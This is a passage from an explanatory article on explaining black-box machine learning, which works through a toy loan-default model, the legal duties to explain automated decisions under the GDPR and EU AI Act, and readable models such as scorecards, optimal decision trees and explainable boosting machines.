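# Explaining black-box machine learning: simpler models, hybrid models, input tests, user-centred design and attention

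## What a black-box model is and the five ways to explain it

Machine learning uses examples to teach a computer a task, whereas older programming would supply a full set of rules. It produces a model, which is a mathematical function that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. A bank's model might use an applicant's financial history to predict the probability of default, and a hospital's might use an eye scan to predict the probability of disease. Many of the most accurate models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they turn inputs into predictions. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make that process, or at least some useful part of it, understandable to the people who build the models, rely on them or are affected by their predictions.

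### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Each item of input is a feature. Income is a feature, and so is one pixel of a photograph or one word of a letter. Imagine a lender whose model has three features, each recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the applicant has missed a payment (M), has high debt (D) and has recently changed address (R). The model computes the risk of default as

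risk = 0.05 + 0.20M + 0.10D + 0.25MD

The product MD equals 1 only for an applicant with both a missed payment and high debt. R does not appear in the formula at all, so the lender collects it to no effect. The lender refuses a loan when the risk is 0.30 or more. For 1,000 applicants the results are these:

| Applicant has | Number of applicants | Predicted risk | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
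| Neither M nor D | 600 | 0.05 | Grant |
| Only M | 150 | 0.25 | Grant |
| Only D | 200 | 0.15 | Grant |
| Both M and D | 50 | 0.60 | Refuse |

Even in this toy model, a missed payment has no single effect on risk. It adds 0.20 for someone with low debt and 0.45 for someone with high debt.

In practice, a learning program sets the numbers in such a formula to fit the training data, here the records of past loans. Developers then try the model on held-out test data, which are past cases with known outcomes that they did not use for training. A lender with 10,000 old loans might train on 8,000 and test on the other 2,000. The Royal Society's *Machine learning*, a 2017 report from the UK's national academy of sciences, describes such splits but warns that the cases a model handles in use may fall far outside the range of the test data.

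Test scores also don't show what a model's predictions are based on, which is why we want explanations. They only measure how often the predictions are right. Suppose that in the old records everyone who had moved house had also missed a payment, and nobody else had. A model that used R in place of M would get the same test score as one that used M, but it would start making mistakes once someone who had always paid on time moved house.

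### Complexity and secrecy

The phrase "black box" has two largely unrelated meanings. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin applies it both to functions too complicated for any human to understand and to proprietary functions. *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a briefing for the UK Parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, describes both meanings.

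Neural networks are usually hard to understand because they are complex. A network consists of layers of small computing units. The bottom layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an image. Each unit in the layers above combines the signals from the layer below, giving some more weight than others, and passes on the result. The top layer produces the prediction. Training strengthens or weakens the connections between units to make the outputs more accurate. After training, as the Royal Society explained, the information is spread across the whole network in complicated patterns of connection strength. An engineer can print out every connection strength and still understand little more, because there may be no single number that does what the 0.20 does in the loan formula.

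Even a short formula is a black box to every applicant if the lender keeps it secret. During the California wildfires of 2018, for example, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019). The Royal Society's policy briefing *Explainable AI* (2019) reports that trade secrets were also central to American disputes over software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

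Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. Publishing a model ends the secrecy, but the model is still complex. If a company released every number in a large neural network, the public would have a function that nobody could follow. Owners also don't always want to publish. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology mentions that companies fear losing a commercial advantage, and that people who know what a fraud detector looks for may change their behaviour to avoid it.

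Opacity also depends on who is looking at the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between opacity to developers, to subject experts and to ordinary users. The lender's statistician can read the loan formula at a glance. A credit officer may read it equally well but still wonder why the combination of M and D should add a further 0.25. An applicant who has never seen an equation with a product term may not understand it at all.

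### What kinds of explanation there are

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how it reaches each prediction. The loan model is interpretable when its formula is visible. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to describe how a finished model behaves. If the lender hid the formula, an auditor could only submit applications and read the predicted risks. The auditor might then report that high debt raised one applicant's risk from 0.25 to 0.60, which would be a post-hoc explanation.

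Writers disagree on whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean the same thing. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) uses the terms interchangeably, while Rudin's case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions depends on distinguishing them. The distinction is worth keeping, whatever the terms, because a person reading an interpretable model sees what produces the decision, while a post-hoc explanation is a separate account that can be wrong.

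A local explanation covers one prediction. For example, this applicant's risk is 0.60 because she has both a missed payment and high debt, and either one alone would have left it below 0.30. A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. In this model, missed payments and high debt raise the risk, especially together, and a change of address never affects it. The Royal Society suggests in its 2019 briefing that a local explanation often helps users most, such as someone who wants to challenge a refused loan, while developers may need a global one to learn where a system will perform well or badly.

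People often confuse two other qualities of an explanation: it is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the refused applicant has also just moved house, and the lender writes that it refused her because of the move. She may well believe this, since lenders might plausibly dislike a new address. But R is not in the formula, and her risk would still have been 0.60 if she hadn't moved. The explanation is therefore plausible but unfaithful, and it could harm her if she waits a year at the same address and then applies again with the same debt and missed payment on file.

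An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model works, not how the world works. People who move often may really default more, but if the loan model doesn't use moves, a faithful explanation of it has to leave them out.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a second, simpler model matched a black box completely, the first would no longer be a black box, so a post-hoc explanation of a true black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is a fair objection to explanations that claim to cover a whole complex model, but it seems too strong for narrower claims. Two queries are enough to show that removing this applicant's high debt lowers her predicted risk from 0.60 to 0.25, however complicated the rest of the model may be. Claims about every case are much harder to establish. An auditor can try all eight combinations of three yes/no features, but thirty such features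 have more than a billion combinations.

### The five approaches

The most direct response to a black box is to make the predictions with a simpler model instead. Candidates include decision trees, which sort cases by a sequence of simple questions, and additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature. But a simple form does not guarantee that people can understand the model. The Royal Society noted in 2017 that an accurate tree may need many thousands of rules, which is too many for anyone to read.

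A hybrid model splits prediction between a readable part and a black-box part. A lender might use a one-line rule to approve everyone without missed payments or high debt, and send the remaining applicants to a neural network.

Input tests leave the model as it is. Someone changes, removes or shuffles part of the input and records how the output changes, as the auditor did with the applicant's debt. People can also use the results of many such tests to train a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the black box. They use the surrogate to explain the black box, which still makes the decisions.

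User-centred design starts with who will receive the explanation and what task they have to do. For example, a rejected applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, while a developer looking for a fault wants to see patterns across thousands of cases. The designer chooses the explanation's content and form to suit the user and task, then tests it with real users.

The remaining approach applies to neural networks that compute attention weights, including those behind today's chatbots. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share one input position receives when the network combines information from several positions. Software can display these weights as shading over the words of a sentence. The shading shows values the network actually computed, but researchers dispute how much they explain the output.

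The five approaches address different parts of the problem, and several can be used together. Simpler models and hybrid models are ways to build a model, while input tests and attention displays are ways to examine one that already exists. User-centred design concerns the person reading the explanation, and it can accompany any of the others. For example, a lender could sensibly build a hybrid model, run input tests on its black-box part and design the refusal letter around what applicants can act on.

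Not everyone can use every approach, either. Replacing a model requires training data and authority over the system. An outsider who can submit cases can run input tests, even on a secret model. Displaying attention requires access to the internals of a network that has attention weights, which the loan model lacks.

### How other classifications divide the field

These five ways are not an established taxonomy, and published classifications divide the field differently. The Royal Society's 2019 briefing has two broad groups: methods that are inherently interpretable because their designers restricted the complexity, and methods that use a second approach to examine a black box. Simpler models belong to the first group and input tests to the second. Hybrid models fit less neatly. The briefing's closest example is what it calls a decomposable system, which works in stages with a readable output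 between them. For Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, researchers built a system in which one neural network turns a retinal scan into a map of features such as haemorrhages, and another turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians can inspect the map, although neither network is itself readable. The briefing treats the needs of different users as a consideration for every method, and user-centred design has much the same role among the five.

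DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave more attention to the user. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the programme, set three challenges: producing more explainable models, designing the interface that presents the explanation, and understanding the psychology of explanation. It outlined three strategies for the models. "Deep explanation" meant altering neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, "interpretable models" meant learning more structured or simpler models, and "model induction" meant experimenting on any model as a black box to infer an approximate, explainable one. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that eleven teams worked on the models and interfaces and a twelfth on the psychology.

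| Approach | Nearest category in the Royal Society's 2019 briefing | Nearest category in DARPA's 2016 call |
|---|---|---|
| Build a simpler model | Inherently interpretable methods | Interpretable models |
| Combine simple and complex | Decomposable systems | Deep explanation, in part |
| Change the inputs | A second approach that examines the black box | Model induction |
| Design for the user | A consideration for all methods | Explanation interface; psychology of explanation |
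| Display attention weights | Saliency maps, which mark influential inputs | Deep explanation |

Afroogh and colleagues argue that the programme brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream and left inherently interpretable designs as something of an afterthought. But the programme's call was for interpretable models as well as the other two strategies, so their criticism better fits what researchers did next.

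The published list closest to these five is probably the one in the Royal Society's 2017 report: restrict the method to simple models, split the task into a pipeline with readable intermediate outputs, train a second system to explain the first, or let people question the machine in dialogue. That list omits attention, and it is unsettled where attention belongs in a classification. *Techniques for Interpretable ML* groups attention models with decision trees and linear models as interpretable by construction, because the weights are part of the model's structure. But people must still extract and interpret the weights after training to learn anything from them, and in that respect an attention display resembles an input test.

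The five ways do not include explanation by example, which justifies a prediction by showing similar past cases. They also leave out mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts do and how they combine to produce its predictions.

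## Deciding who needs an explanation and what it must do

User-centred design should come first among the five approaches, because an explanation that suits one person can be useless to another. In the loan example, at least four kinds of people have an interest in the model.

| Person | What they ask | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where does the model go wrong, and why there? | Whether to change the data or the model before release |
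| Professional user, such as a credit officer | Is this prediction right for this applicant? | Whether to follow the model or overrule it |
| Person judged, such as the applicant | Why did you refuse me, and what could I change? | Whether to challenge the refusal, reapply later or go elsewhere |
| Auditor | Does the model follow the law and the lender's own policy for everyone? | Whether to approve the model |

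### A bank of user questions

Designers can draw these questions from a bank that Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled in *Questioning the AI*. They started from existing explanation techniques and worked out which questions each could answer. The categories include How, Why, Why not and What if. "How to be that" covers what would have to change for a case to get a different prediction, and "How to still be this" covers how much could change without altering the prediction. Three more categories are about the training data, the output and the model's performance.

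The researchers then took the questions to 20 designers and user-experience staff at IBM and asked what the users of their products wanted to know. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and used the remaining 24 to add five new forms of question. Even within the existing categories, users asked questions that were not in the original bank, such as how large the training sample was and which groups it left out.

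The interviews also showed that people usually want an explanation so they can act on it. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. The user can do nothing about a delay caused by weather, but a quick phone call may fix a smaller problem, so the user needs the reason more than the prediction. Another designer, of a clinical tool, found that doctors disliked being told how the system had reached its recommendation. They already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with everything around that choice, such as relevant evidence from medical papers.

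Job titles are therefore only a rough guide to what people need from an explanation. Liao and colleagues found that needs also vary with the stage of use, the type of data, the person's expertise and how serious or urgent the decision is. For example, a credit officer may want to know in her first week what records the model was trained on, but a year later she may want an explanation only when a score surprises her.

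The question bank is a good checklist for interviews with real applicants, but it can't show how often applicants ask each question. The researchers interviewed designers at a single company, not users, and most of the products were for analysis and decision support. A follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), turned the bank into a method in which users' questions guide the choice of technique, the design and the evaluation. The team tried it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

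### What people expect of an explanation

A list of questions does not specify what makes a good answer. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviewed social science research on how people explain things to each other and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

"Contrastive" means that someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Suppose the refused applicant's brother has a missed payment but low debt, and the lender gave him a loan. If she asks why it refused her and not him, the answer is her high debt, which raises the risk from his 0.25 to her 0.60. Suppose a friend with high debt and no missed payment also got a loan. If she asks why the lender refused her and not the friend, the answer is her missed payment, which raises the risk from 0.15 to 0.60. Both answers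 correctly explain the same refusal, and the lender can't choose between them without knowing which comparison she has in mind.

Contrastive questions also make the lender's job easier. *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017) takes up the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that the explainer only has to understand how two cases differ and can ignore everything they share. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that another philosopher, David-Hillel Ruben, considers the contrast less important because he thinks older theories of explanation can handle it, but the lender's task is simpler whoever is right.

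A contrast is close to a counterfactual, which is a changed version of the case that would have received a different decision. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that the two are hard to tell apart when only two decisions are possible. When there are more, they differ. If the lender could also offer a smaller loan, "why did you refuse me rather than offer me less?" would be a different question from "what would get me the full amount?"

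People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are content with one or two causes from a long list. This keeps a letter short, but it lets the lender pick a true cause that happens to suit it. The specification should settle in advance how to choose the causes, for example by requiring the letter to list every feature whose change alone would have reversed the decision.

Explanations are social because the speaker fits them to what the listener already believes. If the applicant thinks her recent move cost her the loan, a good letter tells her it played no part, even though a full account of the formula wouldn't mention it. Miller also found that causes work better than probabilities. Telling her that 60% of similar people default will probably leave her unsatisfied unless the lender explains what makes them similar.

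These findings are about plausibility, though. A letter citing the move as the reason could be contrastive, brief and consistent with her beliefs, but still unfaithful to the model.

### When the public prefers accuracy

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, used two citizens' juries to test whether people always want an explanation. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members of the public, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and debating. The juries contributed to a project on explaining AI decisions, run by the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute.

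Jurors chose between three imaginary systems for each of four scenarios. System A was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

| Scenario | Votes for A (full explanation) | Votes for B (partial) | Votes for C (none, most accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
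| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical scenarios, almost everyone chose better accuracy over an explanation. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but don't care about the order the balls came out. In the other two scenarios, most jurors wanted at least a partial explanation. They thought explanations would help people improve their prospects and help others find and correct bias.

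The juries did not consider loans, but a refused loan seems closer to a failed job application than to a stroke, because the applicant can learn from the reasons and try again. The sample was small, at 36 people, and the two juries differed on recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose system B, while Manchester split evenly between the three systems. The organisers also built the trade-off between accuracy and explanation into the scenarios, and set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear. The votes therefore show what these jurors would give up if explanation reduced accuracy, but a lender can't use them to judge whether it does.

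### What the law requires

Where the law requires an explanation, the lender must give one whatever the public prefers. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

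For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. As van der Veer and colleagues noted in 2021, the regulation mentions an explanation only in recital 71, in the non-binding preamble, because legislators had removed it from the binding articles. The CJEU, the EU's Court of Justice, gave a much clearer answer in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reference agency, ran an automated check on her. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the CJEU what the agency had to do.

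The Court answered that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used and how. Providing an algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, telling the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result could be enough. This counterfactual explanation answers the "What if" and "How to be that" questions in the question bank.

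The words "actually applied" seem to require an explanation to be faithful as well as clear. A letter that gave the applicant's move as the reason would fail, however easy it was to read. A company also can't refuse to answer just by claiming trade secrets. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), it must submit the supposed secret to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

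The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence where it does. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanations must be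 good enough for consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

On its plain wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules defining that category do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Chapter III rules that classify systems as high-risk and impose duties on those who make and use them. For systems such as credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. It also exempts many systems already in use before the Chapter III date unless their design changes significantly. A lender could argue that its existing model falls outside Article 86, but it would be safer to prepare the explanation than to rely on that argument.

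In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone a loan. "Your score was too low" would be a poor reason because it only restates the refusal, while "You have a missed payment and high debt" at least names the facts behind it. But a reason need not tell the applicant what to change, so an American letter could meet this duty and still leave out the counterfactual that the CJEU suggested.

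### Writing the specification

None of these laws prescribes a technique, so the lender has to turn its duties and its users' needs into requirements that a developer can implement and a tester can check. It can do this in a short written specification that names the user, the question, the decision that depends on the answer, the form of the answer and the test the answer must pass. The specification should also name a member of staff who is responsible for it. The ICO (2019), in its report with the Alan Turing Institute, recommended standard internal accountability for the same purpose.

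Here are two specifications for the loan model, one for the refused applicant and one for the lender's auditor.

| | Refused applicant | Lender's auditor |
|---|---|---|
| User | A member of the public with a missed payment, high debt and a recent move | A member of staff with full access to the model |
| Question | Why did you refuse me, and what would change the decision? | Does a change of address ever affect a decision? |
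| Decision | Whether to pay down debt, dispute the record or go elsewhere | Whether to approve the model |
| Form of answer | A letter of a few sentences | A table of predictions for every combination of features |
| Test | The model grants the loan when the lender makes the stated change, and readers can say what the change is | A second auditor repeats the comparison and gets the same result |

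To write the letter, the lender changes one feature at a time and reruns the model. The lender can then tell her that it refused her because she had both a missed payment and high debt, that neither alone would have led to a refusal, and that her move made no difference.

The letter should include both facts, even though saving money would help her with only one of them. She can't undo a missed payment, but she can dispute it if the record is wrong. The letter should also give the amount at which debt counts as high, because she can't follow the advice "reduce your debt" without knowing by how much. And it should say how long the lender will stand by the answer. If the lender lowered its limit to 0.20 next month, it would refuse her even after she paid off the debt, because her risk would still be 0.25.

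The lender can test whether the letter is faithful to the model by rerunning the model. To test whether people understand the letter, the lender could show it to 20 people who have never seen the model, ask them what the applicant should do, and require at least 16 correct answers. This is only a minimum check on the wording. Finding out whether explanations improve people's decisions requires proper experiments.

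The auditor can't use this letter, because it covers only one applicant. Suppose the model added 0.30 to the risk of anyone who had moved recently but had neither a missed payment nor high debt. It would refuse those people at a risk of 0.35, yet every sentence of the applicant's letter would still be true. To rule this out, the auditor needs the predictions for all eight combinations of the three features. For each of the four combinations of missed payment and debt, she compares the predictions with and without a recent move. In the real loan model all four pairs match, so a recent move doesn't affect the prediction.

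She may also have questions that need other evidence, such as how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. If the predicted risks are right, 30 of the 50 would default and 20 would repay. The lender can't check this against its own records, because it never lent them the money. It can only check the model's prediction of about 98 defaults among the 950 people it accepted.

The auditor's table would be just as unhelpful to the applicant. She might find her own row and the nearest row that ends in a loan if the table covered three features, but not if it covered thirty. A thirty-feature table would be the kind of complete but unreadable answer that the CJEU rejected.

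Writing down the question narrows the choice of approach. The first nine rows below use Liao and colleagues' categories, with examples from lending. The last two cover questions that arise with hybrid models and with neural networks that process text.

| Question | Example | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| How | What does the model take into account overall? | A simpler model that people can read, or a surrogate if the black box has to stay |
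| Why | Why is my risk 0.60? | Read the calculation if the model is simple; otherwise run input tests on this case |
| Why not | Why did my brother get a loan when I didn't? | Input tests on the features that differ |
| What if | What would happen if I paid off my debt? | An input test that changes that feature |
| How to be that | What is the least I must change to get the loan? | A search for the nearest counterfactual |
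| How to still be this | How much more could I borrow elsewhere and still qualify? | Input tests over a range of values |
| Training data | Whose past loans did the model learn from? | Written documentation, which none of the five approaches replaces |
| Output | What does 0.60 mean, and what happens next? | Plain wording that the designer has tried out on users |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong about people like me? | Results on held-out test data, broken down by group |
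| Which part decided | Did the simple rule or the neural network handle my case? | A hybrid model that records which part it used |
| Which words counted | Which phrases in my letter did the network draw on? | Attention weights as a first clue, with input tests to check them |

A lender should specify what its auditor needs from an explanation before it chooses a model. If the model uses thirty yes/no features, the auditor can't test every combination, so she can rule out that address affects any applicant's decision only if she can read the model.

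## Building a model simple enough to read

With a readable model, the auditor only has to check that it has no term for a change of address. Scorecards, rule lists, decision trees and additive models can all be simple enough to check this way. Their basic forms are decades old, but programs have recently become much better at fitting them to data.

### Scorecards

A scorecard gives points for a few facts about a case, and a table converts the total into a risk. Doctors use one called CHADS2 to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over each count for 1 point, and an earlier stroke counts for 2. The risk rises from 1.9% at 0 points to 18.2% at 6.

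A panel of experts chose the CHADS2 points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, introduced a program called RiskSLIM that chooses them from data. It converts a score into a risk with the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The score is a starting value plus the points. Its unit is log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A score of 0 means a risk of 50%, and every score gives a risk between 0% and 100%.

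One possible scorecard for the loan model starts at −3 and adds 2 points for a missed payment and 1 for high debt.

| Applicant has | Score | Risk on the card | Risk in the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither M nor D | −3 | 5% | 5% |
| Only D | −2 | 12% | 15% |
| Only M | −1 | 27% | 25% |
| Both M and D | 0 | 50% | 60% |

The risks are slightly off, but at the lender's limit of 30% all four decisions are right.

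To fit a card, RiskSLIM searches sets of small whole numbers, such as −5 to 5, for the one that minimises

average loss + C × number of features used

The loss is small when the card gives high risks to people who later defaulted and low risks to people who didn't, and it is largest for confident mistakes. C is the amount of fit that the developer will give up to drop a feature. If the search finishes, it also proves that no other card within the limits has a lower total, so if the card performs badly, the developer knows to relax the limits rather than search for longer.

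Fitting ordinary decimal weights and rounding them would be easier, but it can distort the model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first feature now counts the same as the third, though it had 1.7 times the weight, and the last three features drop out. The FasterRisk program multiplies the weights by various numbers before rounding and adjusts the conversion table to match. On the loan card, 3 points for a missed payment and 2 for high debt, with each point worth two thirds of a unit of log odds, would give risks of 5%, 16%, 27% and 58%. These are much closer to the loan model's risks, and the user still only adds whole numbers.

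### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the reader takes in order, stopping at the first one that applies. The lender's decisions need only three: if there is no missed payment, grant the loan; otherwise, if debt is high, refuse; otherwise, grant. Read alone, the second rule seems to refuse the 200 applicants who have only high debt, but the first rule has already granted their loans. Long lists are therefore harder to read than they look, because the thirtieth rule applies only to people who match none of the first 29.

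In a decision tree, each split sends a case down one of two branches, until the case reaches an end point, or leaf, which holds the prediction. Most programs since the 1980s have built trees greedily, choosing the best next split without looking further ahead. They try every feature, keep the one that leaves the two groups least mixed, and repeat this within each group. Afterwards they prune branches that don't help.

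*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presented GOSDT, a program that instead looks for the best tree overall. It can minimise the share of cases the tree gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. Suppose we want a tree that reproduces the lender's decisions on its 1,000 applicants, with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf.

| Tree | Leaves | Errors | Total |
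|---|---|---|---|
| Grant everyone | 1 | 50 | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 |
| Split on M only | 2 | 50 | 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 |
| Split on D only | 2 | 50 | 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 |
| Split on M, then on D for those with a missed payment | 3 | 0 | 0.00 + 0.03 = 0.03 |

Neither split reduces the errors by itself. The lender refuses only 50 of the 200 people with a missed payment, so "grant" is still the best prediction for that leaf, as it is for the 250 with high debt. A greedy program that required every split to improve the total would stop at the first row. Measuring how mixed the groups are avoids this problem, but a greedy program still can't go back and change a poor first split.

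GOSDT can rule out whole families of trees at once, so it doesn't have to build every possible tree. Suppose the best tree so far has a total of 0.03, and the finished leaves of a half-built tree already contribute 0.04. Further splits elsewhere can't remove those errors, so the program discards the half-built tree and every tree that could grow from it. If the developer stops the search early, the program reports how far the current tree could be from the best one.

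Optimal decision trees can be much smaller than greedy ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin and colleagues, 2021) shows a greedy tree with 16 leaves and a GOSDT tree with 9 for a standard test problem called Monk 2. The difference in accuracy is usually smaller. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones by 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 10 on some data.

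The main drawback is computing time. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit at thousands of cases and tens of yes/no features for a search to finish within about ten minutes. A feature such as income can quickly reach this limit because the program has to turn it into many yes/no features, one for each possible cut-off. Skipping some cut-offs saves time but can exclude the best tree. Lin and colleagues constructed a data set on which one common shortcut lowered the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

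Greedy splits do the most harm near the top of the tree, where each one affects many cases, and very little near the leaves. Babbar and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches thoroughly for the first few splits and greedily after that. It was over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, with almost no loss of performance. More generally, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that methods which explicitly aim for a small structure take significantly longer to train.

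### Additive models

Trees and rule lists are clumsy when a feature has a gradual effect. If risk rises steadily with age, a tree needs many splits to follow it. An additive model gives each feature its own curve instead and sums the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome, 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, so E[y] is the probability of default. β₀ is a starting value, xⱼ is the value of feature j, and fⱼ is the curve that turns this value into a contribution. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up, usually log odds for yes/no outcomes. A scorecard is an additive model with very coarse curves. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) includes a scorecard for reoffending in Kentucky whose curve for prior arrests has three steps, rising by one point each at two, three and five arrests.

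No sum of separate curves can represent an effect that depends on two features at once. A second version of the model adds terms for chosen pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each pair term is a table that gives a contribution for every combination of the two features' values. Software can display this table as a heat map, which people can read, but a term for three or four features would be much harder to draw.

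### Training an explainable boosting machine

The explainable boosting machine is a widely used additive model of this kind. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released its first implementation in *InterpretML*. "Boosting" means building a model from many small trees, each correcting some of the error left by the previous ones. In ordinary boosting, every tree can use any features, so the finished model combines features in ways that are hard to follow. In an explainable boosting machine, each tree can use only one feature until a later stage adds pairs of features.

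The loan model is small enough to follow by hand. To keep the arithmetic simple, we'll add up plain risks instead of log odds, give the four groups equal weight and assume that people who have moved are equally common in each.

1. The program starts by predicting the average risk, 0.2625, for everyone. This is too high by 0.2125 for people with neither M nor D, by 0.0125 for M only and by 0.1125 for D only, and too low by 0.3375 for people with both.
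2. It fits a small tree to these errors using missed payments alone. On average the prediction is 0.1625 too low for people with a missed payment and 0.1625 too high for everyone else. The program corrects only a small fraction of this, say a tenth, so it adds 0.01625 for the first group and subtracts 0.01625 for the second.
3. It recalculates the errors and fits a tree using debt alone, which leads to a correction of 0.01125 up or down.
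4. It does the same for change of address, finds no difference between movers and non-movers, and changes nothing.
5. It returns to missed payments and repeats the rotation, often thousands of times. The contributions settle at plus or minus 0.1625 for missed payments and plus or minus 0.1125 for debt.
6. It looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors, keeps the most useful ones and trains a term for each in the same way.

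For a feature with many values, such as income, the program first sorts the values into bands. When training ends, it adds up each feature's trees into one stepped curve. To make a prediction, it looks up each feature's contribution on its curve and adds the contributions together.

After step 5, the loan predictions are the best that a purely additive model can do on this scale:

| Applicant has | Risk in the loan model | Additive prediction | Correction still needed |
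|---|---|---|---|
| Neither M nor D | 0.05 | −0.0125 | +0.0625 |
| Only M | 0.25 | 0.3125 | −0.0625 |
| Only D | 0.15 | 0.2125 | −0.0625 |
| Both M and D | 0.60 | 0.5375 | +0.0625 |

Every prediction is off by 0.0625. One is a negative risk, which is impossible, and another would make the lender wrongly refuse the 150 applicants whose only problem is a missed payment. Even with the groups weighted by size, the best additive fit puts these applicants at exactly 0.30, and the lender would still refuse them.

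A single pair term for M and D fixes the problem, because it can hold the four corrections in the last column. A tree with four leaves, one for each group, would also reproduce the loan model exactly.

The loan model doesn't necessarily need a pair term, though. The scorecard is also purely additive, and it got every decision right because it adds log odds instead of risks. How strongly two features seem to interact depends partly on the scale the model uses.

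The pair term also changes how people should read the other terms. The boosting machine's curve for missed payments has a single step of 0.325, the average of the 0.20 and 0.45 in the lender's formula, and the pair term makes up the difference. The machine and the formula give identical predictions, but anyone who looked only at the curve would overestimate the effect of missed payments for people with low debt.

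### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s, which tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But one team was testing a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

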